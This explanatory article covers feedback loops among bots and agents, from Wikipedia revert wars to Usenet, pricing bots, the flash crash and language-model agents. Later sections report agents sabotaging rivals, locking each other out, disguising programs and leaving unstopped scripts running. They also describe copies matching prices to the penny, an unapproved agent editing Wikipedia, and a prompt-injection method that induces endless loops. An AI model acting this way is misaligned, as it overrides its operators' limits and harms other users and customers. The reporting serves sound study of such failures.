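| Type of revert | Share |
|---|---|
| Links between languages | 49.4% |
| Double redirects | 45.2% |
| Notices and categories | 2.4% |
| Identified fights | 1.4% |
| Summary contains "revert" | 0.4% |
| Other routine work | 0.2% |
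| Not classified | 1.1% |

When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice to the page, and another removes it when the lock expires, usually after 7 or 30 days. A page that administrators lock repeatedly can collect a long series of such reverts without the bots having conflicting goals.

Bots cooperate in this way even more often outside articles. English Wikipedia has a page for reporting vandals, where some bots add reports and others remove them after an administrator has handled the case. This page alone accounts for 54,946 reverts between bots.

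The researchers used their classification to make two estimates for articles in all seven languages. The cautious one counts identified fights, unclassified reverts and reverts with "revert" in the summary. These total 3.5%, and the paper gives 4% as the upper limit. The narrower estimate counts only reverts made within 180 days of the original edit, between bots that reverted each other more than once on the page. It includes 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%. For English articles alone, the narrower estimate is 0.9%.

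An edit summary describes a bot's task but not what triggered it. Two bots that maintained links between languages might have kept changing the same link to lead to different articles, and their summaries would have looked like those of bots updating links after a person renamed an article. The samples reduce the risk of confusing the two cases but don't eliminate it.

There is a limit to how far the estimate could be wrong. Across all types, 30,642 reverts were both repeated on the same page and made less than 180 days after the edit they undid. More than half of these concerned links between languages. Even if all of them belonged to fights, fights would make up 5.5% of all reverts.

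### Two loops of 41 reverts

Some of the fights that Geiger and Halfaker did find were true self-sustaining loops. One was between Mathbot, which maintained 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and FrescoBot, which corrected the way editors wrote links.

To make a Wikipedia link display words other than the title of the page it leads to, an editor writes the title, a vertical bar and the words to display. Mathbot always used this form, even when the title and the displayed words were the same, so its link to the philosopher Xenocrates contained his name twice. FrescoBot treated the repetition as a mistake and removed it, and Mathbot's next daily update restored it.

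The speed of the loop depended on FrescoBot, which visited every month or two. The loop ran from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts, or about one every three weeks, although the two developers had never disagreed about how the links should look. Readers of the lists would not have noticed the changes, because both forms of the link look the same on the page. The developer fixed the bot after someone raised the problem in a discussion.

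The loop between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II was over 200 times as fast. AnomieBOT repairs broken references. CyberBot II looked for references whose web links no longer worked and was supposed to add a link to a saved copy in the Internet Archive. In July 2016, a bug made it delete part of the reference instead:

1. CyberBot II finds a reference with a dead link and damages it.
2. AnomieBOT detects the broken reference and restores it.
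3. The link in the restored reference is still dead, so CyberBot II damages it again.

On the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, this led to 41 reverts in four days, or one every 2.3 hours. The article on the songwriter Rico Love had 35 reverts, and the one on the broadcaster Dougie Vipond had 31. In total, the bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. CyberBot II kept labeling its edits as "rescuing" sources, because the developer had written that summary for the intended task, so anyone who read only the summaries would have mistaken the damage for a repair.

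Several Wikipedia editors alerted CyberBot II's developer, who turned the bot off, fixed the bug, and turned the bot back on. The fix didn't require any changes to AnomieBOT.

A limit like the one Moore recommends for vacation replies, allowing each bot to make the same change to a page only once in seven days, would have stopped the 2016 loop in its first day. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have continued, since each already waited weeks before repeating an edit.

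### Loops that follow from people's decisions

In another case, two bots received contradictory instructions. On 20 August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of video games from "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the longer name but forgot to delete an older instruction on the category's page that pointed the longer name to the shorter one. RussBot followed that older instruction and moved the articles back. Cydebot then moved them again.

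The loop was short because RussBot's developer was watching the bot's edits and removed the old instruction. The developer also suggested a change to Cydebot to prevent a repeat. Both bots had done what their operators intended, and the contradiction was on the wiki.

Mathbot was also in a loop caused by a real disagreement between people. Its lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a title. The mathematics editors found these links useful for coordinating their work, but English Wikipedia's guidelines discourage them. Several bots replaced the links, and Mathbot put them back in its next update.

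Mathbot's developer wanted the other bots to leave the lists alone, while those bots' operators wanted the lists moved out of the encyclopedia proper, so fixing a bug could not settle the dispute. Dozens of editors debated the question for two months, writing 17,500 words. Eventually, Mathbot followed the guidelines in its public lists and kept separate lists for the mathematics editors.

### A later sample

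In 2021, Newcomb and Mangane, students at the University of Minnesota's GroupLens laboratory, examined edits that four busy bots had made to English Wikipedia in the first three weeks of January 2019. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, they found malfunctions but no conflict between bots.

In many of the reverts, a bot undid its own work. AvicBot, for example, maintained lists of pages in certain categories, and its lists returned to an earlier state whenever a page entered a category and then left it. People often removed AnomieBOT's edits while reverting another person's. Of its article edits that people reverted, 93% were reverted along with a human edit.

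On 7 January, a fault caused RonBot to start adding footballers to a category for players with no stated position, although most of them had one. People reverted 429 of its edits during the three weeks and asked administrators to block the bot. Its operator was working on a fix two or three days later.

The students also found a short loop between a bot and human editors. The editors changed a template, Cyberbot I restored it, and the editors changed it again. After six edits, someone ended the loop by moving the page.

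The study counted a revert only if it came within 24 hours of the original edit. This limit would catch a loop as fast as the one between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II but miss a slower one like that between Mathbot and FrescoBot. The sample of four bots and three weeks of edits is also too small to estimate a rate for Wikipedia as a whole.

### What remains of the first count

Tsvetkova and colleagues correctly traced most reverts between bots to work on links between language editions. In Geiger and Halfaker's data, this work accounts for about half of the reverts between bots on the English Wikipedia and over 75% in each of the other six editions. The case of Mathbot and FrescoBot also supports the claim that harmless bots can undo each other's work for years without anyone intending it.

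The claim that Wikipedia bots often fight over edits does not hold up, because it treated reverts as disagreements and at least nine in ten were not. Geiger and Halfaker studied a different set of languages and a longer period than the original study, and they did not publish a separate rate of conflict for 2001 to 2010. The rate may have been higher then, when Wikipedia's rules for bots were newer. But bots responded to each other's reverts far too rarely for most reverts to have been fights.

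Those who believed the conflict had ended by 2013 were partly right, because the move to Wikidata removed the main source of reverts. But the move could not prevent loops with other causes, such as the 2016 bug.

In *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), two of the first study's authors discussed the wider meaning of their findings. Floridi concluded that even good mechanisms may not produce a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration. Wikipedia already had such rules, and the small number of real loops is some evidence that they work, although nobody has measured Wikipedia without them.

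### What bot approval catches

Yasseri had told a news agency that the conflicts were mainly due to a lack of central supervision. Halfaker called this dubious, because English Wikipedia has a Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee that has existed in some form since 2004. Many other editions have similar groups.

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator must request approval for each task and show that it is harmless, useful and in line with what other editors want. The Bot Approvals Group usually allows a short supervised trial, and anyone can comment on the request. After approval, the operator remains responsible for repairing any damage. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task.

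This process can catch a bot with an unpopular goal, but it is less suited to catching loops because it does not require testing a new bot against the rules of bots already running. Reviewers would have had to notice that Mathbot wrote links in a form that FrescoBot corrected. A trial of a few days would probably have ended before FrescoBot's next visit. The other loops arose from a bug and a forgotten instruction, neither of which would have appeared in a description of the task.

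The policy's usual maximum of 20 edits a minute does not help either, because reverts on the same page came hours apart for CyberBot II and AnomieBOT and weeks apart for Mathbot and FrescoBot.

The remaining safeguard is the people who watch the pages. Other editors had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. Many bots have an emergency stop button, and some obey a tag that keeps them off a particular page. However, Wikipedia hides approved bots' edits from its list of recent changes by default, which keeps routine work from crowding out other edits but makes a slow loop easier to miss. The two loops described above each reached 41 reverts before someone intervened, one after four days and the other after 30 months.

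Approval also depends on operators applying for it. In March 2026, editors discovered that an account called TomWikiAssist was a language-model agent. It had written several articles and edited others, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Gizmodo reports that Wikipedia blocked the account indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval. A post on the agent's own blog acknowledged that nobody had applied for approval.

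## Bots that react to each other's posts and prices

A post on a discussion site can trigger every program that reads the site, including the one that wrote it. This happened in March 1993 on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups whose servers copied messages to one another.

### A moderation bot that answered itself

Richard Depew, a Usenet user from Ohio, wrote a bot called ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation) to cancel posts from sites that let people write anonymously. It sent control messages telling Usenet servers to delete the posts. According to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the bot's test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages. After reacting to one post, ARMM reacted to its own control message, then to the new message this produced, and so on.

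In one night, the bot sent over 200 messages to news.admin.policy, a group about running Usenet. The current Jargon File entry dates this to 30 March, and an older edition to 31 March. The Internet Society's history of junk mail (2017) also gives a figure of 200, and describes the incident as the first use of the word "spam" for a Usenet post.

Each message copied the subject line, the message ID and some other headers from the previous message and added text to them, so the headers grew until they filled several screens. On a screen with 24 lines of 80 characters, adding about 30 characters per message would fill three screens by the 200th message.

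The long headers also suggest that the loop was a single chain in which each message triggered one more (m = 1), although the Jargon File calls the event an "explosion". If each message had triggered two more, the loop would have reached 200 messages in only about seven rounds, and seven additions to the header would hardly fill several screens.

The messages crashed at least one mail system. Every server that carried the group received a copy of each message, which angered people who paid for the phone line that delivered their Usenet messages. ARMM could have avoided the loop by ignoring its own posts.

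### Reply bots in pairs

A bot that ignores its own posts can still get into a loop with another bot. Many bots on social media sites such as Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) reply to posts automatically, and two kinds of trigger are common.

A keyword-triggered bot replies to any post that contains a certain word or phrase. Two such bots form a loop if each one's standard reply contains the other's keyword. Suppose one bot answers every post that mentions "metres" with a conversion into feet, and another answers every post that mentions "feet" with a conversion into metres. One post about a wall ten metres high would start the loop. If the second bot reacted only to "inches", the exchange would end after one reply.

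A reply-triggered bot responds whenever someone answers one of its posts. Two of these bots can keep replying to each other regardless of what they write, as two autoresponders can. Limiting each account to one reply per discussion would stop both kinds of loop.

A given pair of bots with fixed rules either loops or doesn't. A bot that uses a language model is less predictable, because its wording varies and it may be allowed to leave a post unanswered. For a large group of such bots, m is an average that researchers have to measure.

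### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which lists over 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Many of these agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found very few long chains of replies, which should be common on such a site if agents readily triggered replies from each other. Of all comments, 93.5% received no reply, and the average was 0.07 replies per comment. Treating that average as m, one comment leads to about 1.08 comments in total, including itself.

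The average post received 7.7 direct replies from the agents, 110 times as many as the average comment. A post therefore started several chains, but nearly all of them ended after the first reply.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) examined 11.25 million comments and found that 6.6% were replies to other comments. This gives almost the same value of m, 0.066 replies per comment. A few bots that posted short, formulaic replies lowered the average. They dominated 3,504 discussions, which averaged about 1,700 comments each and held over half of all comments but almost no nested replies. Excluding those discussions, m would be about 0.14, still far below 1.

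The chains were short partly because authors rarely came back. In *Form Without Function* (2026), which covers 519,297 posts with at least one comment, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. In 85.6% of the discussions, no comment received a reply. Of the remaining roughly 74,600, only about 3% reached a third level (a reply to a reply to a comment).

Larger discussions were only slightly deeper. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) compared the number of comments in a discussion, n, with the length of its longest chain. If m averaged exactly 1 and varied by chance, the longest chain would grow in proportion to the square root of n, so a discussion with 100 times as many comments would be ten times as deep. On Moltbook, it grew in proportion to n to the power of 0.1, so the larger discussion would be only 1.6 times as deep.

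A few chains were much longer than these averages would suggest. The deepest chain in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* had 5 levels, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found one with 7, but *Form Without Function* found one with 47. Even with m at 0.14, a chain of 47 levels would almost never occur by chance. As with the Wikipedia bots, m was probably close to 1 in a few places despite the low average. The depth alone doesn't show whether two agents were replying to each other or many agents took part.

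Counting levels can also miss a loop. An agent that keeps no record of its earlier comments might comment on the same post every time it sees the post, and all those comments would be at the first level. *Form Without Function* counts 58,747 cases in which an agent left five or more comments under a post it had not written. Some of these may be such loops, although deliberate advertising would look the same.

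Human influence is harder to measure. Agents on Moltbook can be linked to human operators, and a count of replies doesn't distinguish the ones an operator requested. If operators requested some of them, the agents triggered each other even less often than the figure of 0.07 suggests. Operators may also have told their agents to post sparingly, so the low figure doesn't show how they would behave without such instructions.

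### A $23 million book

Programs that react to prices can form a loop in which the price grows while the number of events stays steady. In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he followed the two new copies and worked out the sellers' rules:

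1. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook.
2. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered it. He thought bordeebook charged more to cover that purchase and relied on its many good ratings to attract a buyer anyway.

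One full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684, a rise of nearly 27%. Soon after Eisen began watching, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds at this rate would raise it almost exactly to $23,698,655.93, the peak it reached on 18 April.

In this loop, m is 1 because each price change triggers one change by the other seller, but the prices themselves grow. ARMM's headers also grew while m stayed at about 1, but ARMM added text in each round, whereas the booksellers' programs multiplied the price.

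Whether the price rises or falls depends on the product of the two factors. In the table below, the middle column uses the real factors, and the last column assumes that both sellers undercut each other by multiplying by 0.9983, for a product of about 0.9966:

| Rounds | Product 1.2684 | Product 0.9966 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 | $96.65 |
| 20 | $11,623 | $93.42 |
| 30 | $125,000 | $90.30 |
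| 40 | $1.35 million | $87.27 |
| 52 | $23.4 million | $83.78 |

If the product of the two sellers' price multipliers were below 1, the price would fall until it reached a minimum set by one of the sellers. It would take about 204 rounds to halve, so at one round a day the owners would have months to notice. The price stays constant only if the product is exactly 1. Since profnath undercut by just 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have sent the price upwards. A markup of 1%, for example, would have doubled it roughly every 84 days.

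The same rule applies to longer loops. If three sellers in a loop each set their price by multiplying the next seller's price by some factor, prices rise when the product of the three factors is greater than 1.

On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. That was again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's program was still applying its old rule. A change on one side had been enough to end the rise. An upper limit in either program would also have stopped it. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, for example, bordeebook's would have settled at about $254.

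Eisen doubted that he had found the only example. This loop was easy to spot because the price was absurd and both sellers' prices were public. A loop that stopped at twice the normal price would be harder to spot because the book would just look expensive.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs react to prices much faster, and they also react to how much other traders buy and sell. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall, which became known as the flash crash.

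In a report that September, staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014), contains much of the same account. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began using an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

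The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This made a feedback loop possible. If other traders passed an extra 1,000 contracts among themselves, the program would try to sell about 90 more in the next minute, even if the extra trading brought in no new buyers. Unlike an autoresponder, the program could not continue forever, because it would stop after selling 75,000 contracts.

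High-frequency traders were among the first to buy. These are firms whose programs buy and sell very large numbers of contracts but hold few at any time. Using confidential records of every trade, Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts. These accounts bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, and then some of them began to sell quickly. The buyers were often other high-frequency traders, who also wanted to sell soon. The researchers call this the "hot potato" effect.

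In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these accounts traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

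The fall had spread to other markets, where some trades took place at senseless prices even after the E-mini began to recover. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes.

It is unclear whether the hot-potato trading was a self-sustaining loop, because outside selling never stopped. Sales by investors who were reducing their holdings over the day fell only slightly, from about 7,000 contracts a minute during the fall to about 6,500 during the recovery. Purchases by investors who were increasing their holdings rose from about 5,800 a minute to 7,400. The pause may therefore have helped by giving buyers time to return.

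### How much the hot potato explains

The repeated trades account for much of the volume in those 14 seconds, but their effect on the price is less certain. When traders resell contracts to each other, the number that someone else must eventually buy stays the same. The trading could lower the price only indirectly, for example by making the fund's program sell faster or by driving other buyers away.

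Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Part of their evidence comes from the three days before the crash, when these traders made 34% of the sales that accepted an existing offer to buy, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold in this way before the price dropped. They quickly took the last offers at the old price, which left slower traders to deal at the new one. On a calm day, this makes a small price change happen milliseconds sooner, but in a falling market it can lead slower firms to stop buying, which makes the next drop more likely.

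A later version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, which a finance journal accepted in 2016, places more emphasis on another finding, that high-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes during the fall much as they had on the previous three days. The programs seem to have behaved as usual, as with retries and vacation replies.

The regulators based part of their report on an early version of this research, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The trading records are also confidential, and the researchers thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever be able to check their results.

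Some market participants doubted the official account from the start. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported their doubts and suggested that the hot potato might be a distraction. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program never placed orders for immediate sale. If so, the program only waited for buyers and would have put less pressure on the price. However, Menkveld and Yueshen obtained data on the fund's trades and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price.

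*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers another explanation for why prices fell so far. Traders normally buy a security where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps prices in different markets close and lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in the others. When this activity broke down, the fund had to rely on the buyers in its own market. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the stocks whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash. In Menkveld and Yueshen's account, the crash came partly from programs that stopped reacting to each other, which is the opposite of a loop. They call their evidence suggestive.

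Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, used commercially available records of completed trades and waiting orders, timed to the millisecond. They found that the large sale, together with an already nervous market, was enough to explain the crash, and they reproduced a crash in a simulation. They considered it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the US government accused of placing deceptive orders, had caused it. Because their records don't identify the traders, they couldn't measure how often high-frequency firms sold to each other.

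Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the fall. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began, so anyone relying on them saw outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system labeled those reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately. Traders may have stopped buying because they could not trust the prices, then returned when the labels showed which ones were old. But the delay may have been only a by-product of the heavy trading, and the researchers called their evidence on this point preliminary.

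## Loops among language-model agents

A language-model agent can answer almost any message, in different words each time, whereas an autoresponder can only send its notice and the booksellers' programs could only multiply a price. One agent's output can therefore nearly always serve as input for another. But an agent can also detect that a conversation is making no progress and stop replying, while a vacation autoresponder stops only if its author gave it a record of earlier replies.

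An agent with shell access can also start a script or schedule a job that keeps running long after the conversation that led to it.

A long loop among agents can become expensive because each round may cost more than the last. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe an agent that adds every answer and tool result to a message history, then sends the whole history to the model again. Models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. If every round adds 500 tokens, n rounds send 500 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total, or about 2.5 million for 100 rounds and 250 million for 1,000. The total grows with the square of the number of rounds until the history reaches the longest input the model accepts, and more slowly after that.

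### Four attempts to make agents loop

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a group of agents that had their own email accounts, storage and access to the chat service Discord. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports the results. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that by default wakes each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw also lets agents schedule jobs for set times, but these agents rarely did so unless their owners told them to.

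During the set-up, one agent that had been told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering emails it had already answered. The researchers first told it to find its own way of tracking its replies, then limited it to unread messages. Unlike autoresponders answering each other, an agent that regularly checks its email can keep sending the same reply even if nobody writes back.

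The researchers then tried four times to cause a loop on purpose, using an agent called Ash and, in the last two attempts, another called Flux. Both ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

They first asked Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, checked at growing intervals for about three minutes, and reported that the files were stable.

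The researcher next tried to make Ash trigger itself by asking it to record the time of its last check in a file and monitor that same file, so that every check would change the file. Ash instead started two shell scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the set-up was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and the difficulty of ending the scripts later. It then offered to build a larger version and left both scripts running. The AI Scientist had also written a program that kept running, though no one had asked for that.

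In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux on Discord to compare notes on their projects. Flux could see its own earlier posts there, labelled with its user ID, but thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began to publish its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash identified the mistake but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation. The Usenet bot ARMM also reacted to its own posts, but it had no way to discover this.

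Only the last attempt produced a long exchange. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, then gave them an opening question about coordination. They exchanged messages for about an hour, designed a protocol for working together, and then stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going. During the exchange, Flux also set up a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

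Telling the agents to end each message with a question was nearly the same as telling them to loop, since each message prompted another. The relay therefore shows that two agents can sustain a loop that a person sets up, but not that they would start one on their own.

### Nine days or one hour

The current version of the study says that the relay lasted about one hour, on 8 February, and that the agents ended it themselves. The first version said that it ran for at least nine days and used roughly 60,000 tokens, and that the owner had intervened. Press accounts describe the longer relay, and The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* repeats both figures.

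Even by the original figures, the exchange was slow, at 60,000 tokens (about 45,000 words) over nine days, or fewer than 300 tokens an hour. The correction to the relay's ending is more important, because the loop was first reported to have needed a person to stop it and in fact did not.

The researchers had designed these tests after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other without end, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. If the exchange needed prompting that often, m between the two agents was below 1, as it was for most agents on Moltbook.

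An agent may also decide to stop responding but be unable to do so. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the Discord server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, yet it answered whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to block incoming messages. Between two agents, such announcements could keep a loop going, since each one is a message that the other agent may answer. OpenClaw does let agents stay silent after its regular checks. If an agent finds nothing to do, it returns a set phrase, which OpenClaw discards.

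### Conversations between copies of one model

Anthropic has also let copies of a model talk to each other without a task. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes conversations that tended to move from philosophy to mutual thanks and then to very short or almost empty messages. The researchers had fixed the number of turns, and the conversations ended only when they reached that limit. When the copies could end the conversation themselves, they usually did so before their messages became this short.

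In the company's shop experiment, published in December 2025, one agent ran a small business and another acted as its chief executive. The two sometimes kept exchanging messages through the night. These cases suggest that agents do not reliably end a conversation when they run out of things to discuss, and that having an explicit way to leave may matter more.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

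Agents can also loop by changing a shared state back and forth, as bots did on Wikipedia. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite one Python program in a different language. The program was on a machine that all three could access, and at first none had any information about the others. Whenever one agent installed its version, another had a reason to replace it.

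Unlike Mathbot and FrescoBot, which repeated the same two edits for 30 months, these agents escalated. Every model tested soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage the other agents while protecting its own work. The agents cut off each other's access, disguised their programs, and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. Such scripts can continue a conflict without further decisions by the models that wrote them.

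Anthropic ran 120 episodes of four hours for each model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refuse to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a resolution.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours.

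In many of the truces, the agents left notes for each other explaining their conflicting instructions, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their tasks. In one episode, though, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that the others would accept but that would probably favour Rust.

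In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the sides reached a truce after a fight, with one side first winning by force and later reversing what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

Anthropic wrote the contradictory instructions, so the experiment can compare how models handle such a conflict but can't show how often one arises. Many agents asked for a person to decide which instruction should stand, and the remedy on Wikipedia was similar.

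### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Another of Anthropic's experiments produced something close to a retry storm. Agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Anthropic attributes failures of this kind to the similarity of the agents. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, so if one decides to send requests more often, the others probably will too. When the company started 30 agents at the same time on a different project, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. Random delays like those used for retries could spread out the agents' requests but wouldn't reduce their number.

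Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, although it expects the result to depend on the model and its instructions. It also expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

Similarity can also keep a loop stable. In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale costs. The agents had no direct way to message each other, but they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Exact matching gives a product of 1 in the booksellers' terms, so the price stays where it is. There would be no absurd price to alert anyone, but customers would lose the benefit of competition.

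### The $47,000 loop

In a widely repeated story, two agents ran up a bill of $47,000 by talking to each other for 11 days. The story comes from a 2025 post by GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform for running agents. According to the summary of the post in ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), four agents helped users research market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange.

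The costs for the four weeks were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to only $25,658 of the reported $47,000. In *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, okodi attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs but gives no breakdown. The timing is also unclear. If the loop ran until the end of the fourth week, it began in the middle of the third and can't explain why costs had already risen sevenfold in the second.

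okodi names the engineer Teja Kusireddy as the person who made the incident public, and adds a detailed account in which one agent keeps requesting corrections and another keeps expanding its analysis. That account is a reconstruction. okodi acknowledges that the agents' names are illustrative and that the description follows how such systems typically fail.

Both GetOnStack and okodi were developing products to prevent such incidents, and ZenML warns that the original post is partly a product pitch. The mechanism is plausible, since it needs only two agents that answer every request and no limit on their exchange. The reported amount and duration come from a single company's account.

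### $50,000 in under an hour

A source with less direct interest in the story reported a similar bill in 2026. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by Google's security company Mandiant on the risks of AI in business, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details of the case. A financial company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.

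This is about $3.30 a call and at least $14 a second, compared with $10 a second in Milkie Way's loop. The agent made more than four calls a second, and large models usually take longer than a quarter of a second to answer, so it probably made many calls in parallel or spent most of the money on other services.

Only one agent was involved. Each failed attempt led to another, as happens with a client that has no retry limit. Unlike such a client, which repeats the same request, an agent can try a different correction each time, so a check for identical requests might have missed the loop. Mandiant sells security services. The account doesn't name the financial company, so outsiders can't check the figures.

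### How often agents repeat themselves

Traces, which record what agents did at each step, give researchers a better idea of how common these failures are than single incidents do. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the collection, which sorts failures into 14 types. The types include repeating a step without making progress and failing to recognise that a task is complete.

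*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same failure types to agents that carry out investigations. Repetition accounted for 15.7% and failure to recognise when to stop for 12.4%. These are apparently shares of all the failures found rather than of runs, because repetition appeared in well over half of the runs with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers counted 86 cases of repetition with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 with Gemini 3 Flash.

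Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs but only 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition is useful, for example when an agent changes a program and runs the same test again. A safeguard that stopped every run that repeated a step would have stopped most of the successful ones. The figures are also weak evidence of endless loops, because an agent can repeat a step twice and then move on.

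Language models choose each new piece of text based on the text so far, so a phrase or action that has already appeared several times can become more likely to appear again. Shapira and colleagues cite research on such self-reinforcing loops, which newer models have reduced but not eliminated. In models that reason at length before answering, researchers have also traced loops to the models avoiding steps that are correct but harder. Attackers can also cause endless loops by hiding malicious instructions in an agent's input, a method that had a success rate of over 80% in another study cited by Shapira and colleagues.

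### Interrupting a repeating agent

Telling a repeating agent to finish often ends the loop. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses an open model to process genetic data. The model sometimes repeated a tool call after its task was complete, so the developers added a program that detects this and tells the model to write its summary. The program intervened 14 times across six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two loops continued until they reached the maximum number of calls.

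The developers also tested the method on two simulated models, one built to stop when told to and one built never to stop. Without the instruction, both ran to the maximum number of turns. With it, the first stopped at turn 4 and the second still ran to the maximum. Because the developers chose how the simulated models would behave, the test doesn't show how often real models respond to the instruction. It does show why a system needs both measures, because the instruction can rescue a useful run but only the maximum guarantees that a run ends.

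Detecting repetition is harder when the wording changes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that can submit more than one answer to a test question. If an agent submits three or more answers in a row without doing other work, a second language model judges whether they all mean the same thing. If they do, the safeguard ends the run. This check can catch an agent that is rewording one answer without stopping an agent that is correcting itself.

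### What turn limits miss

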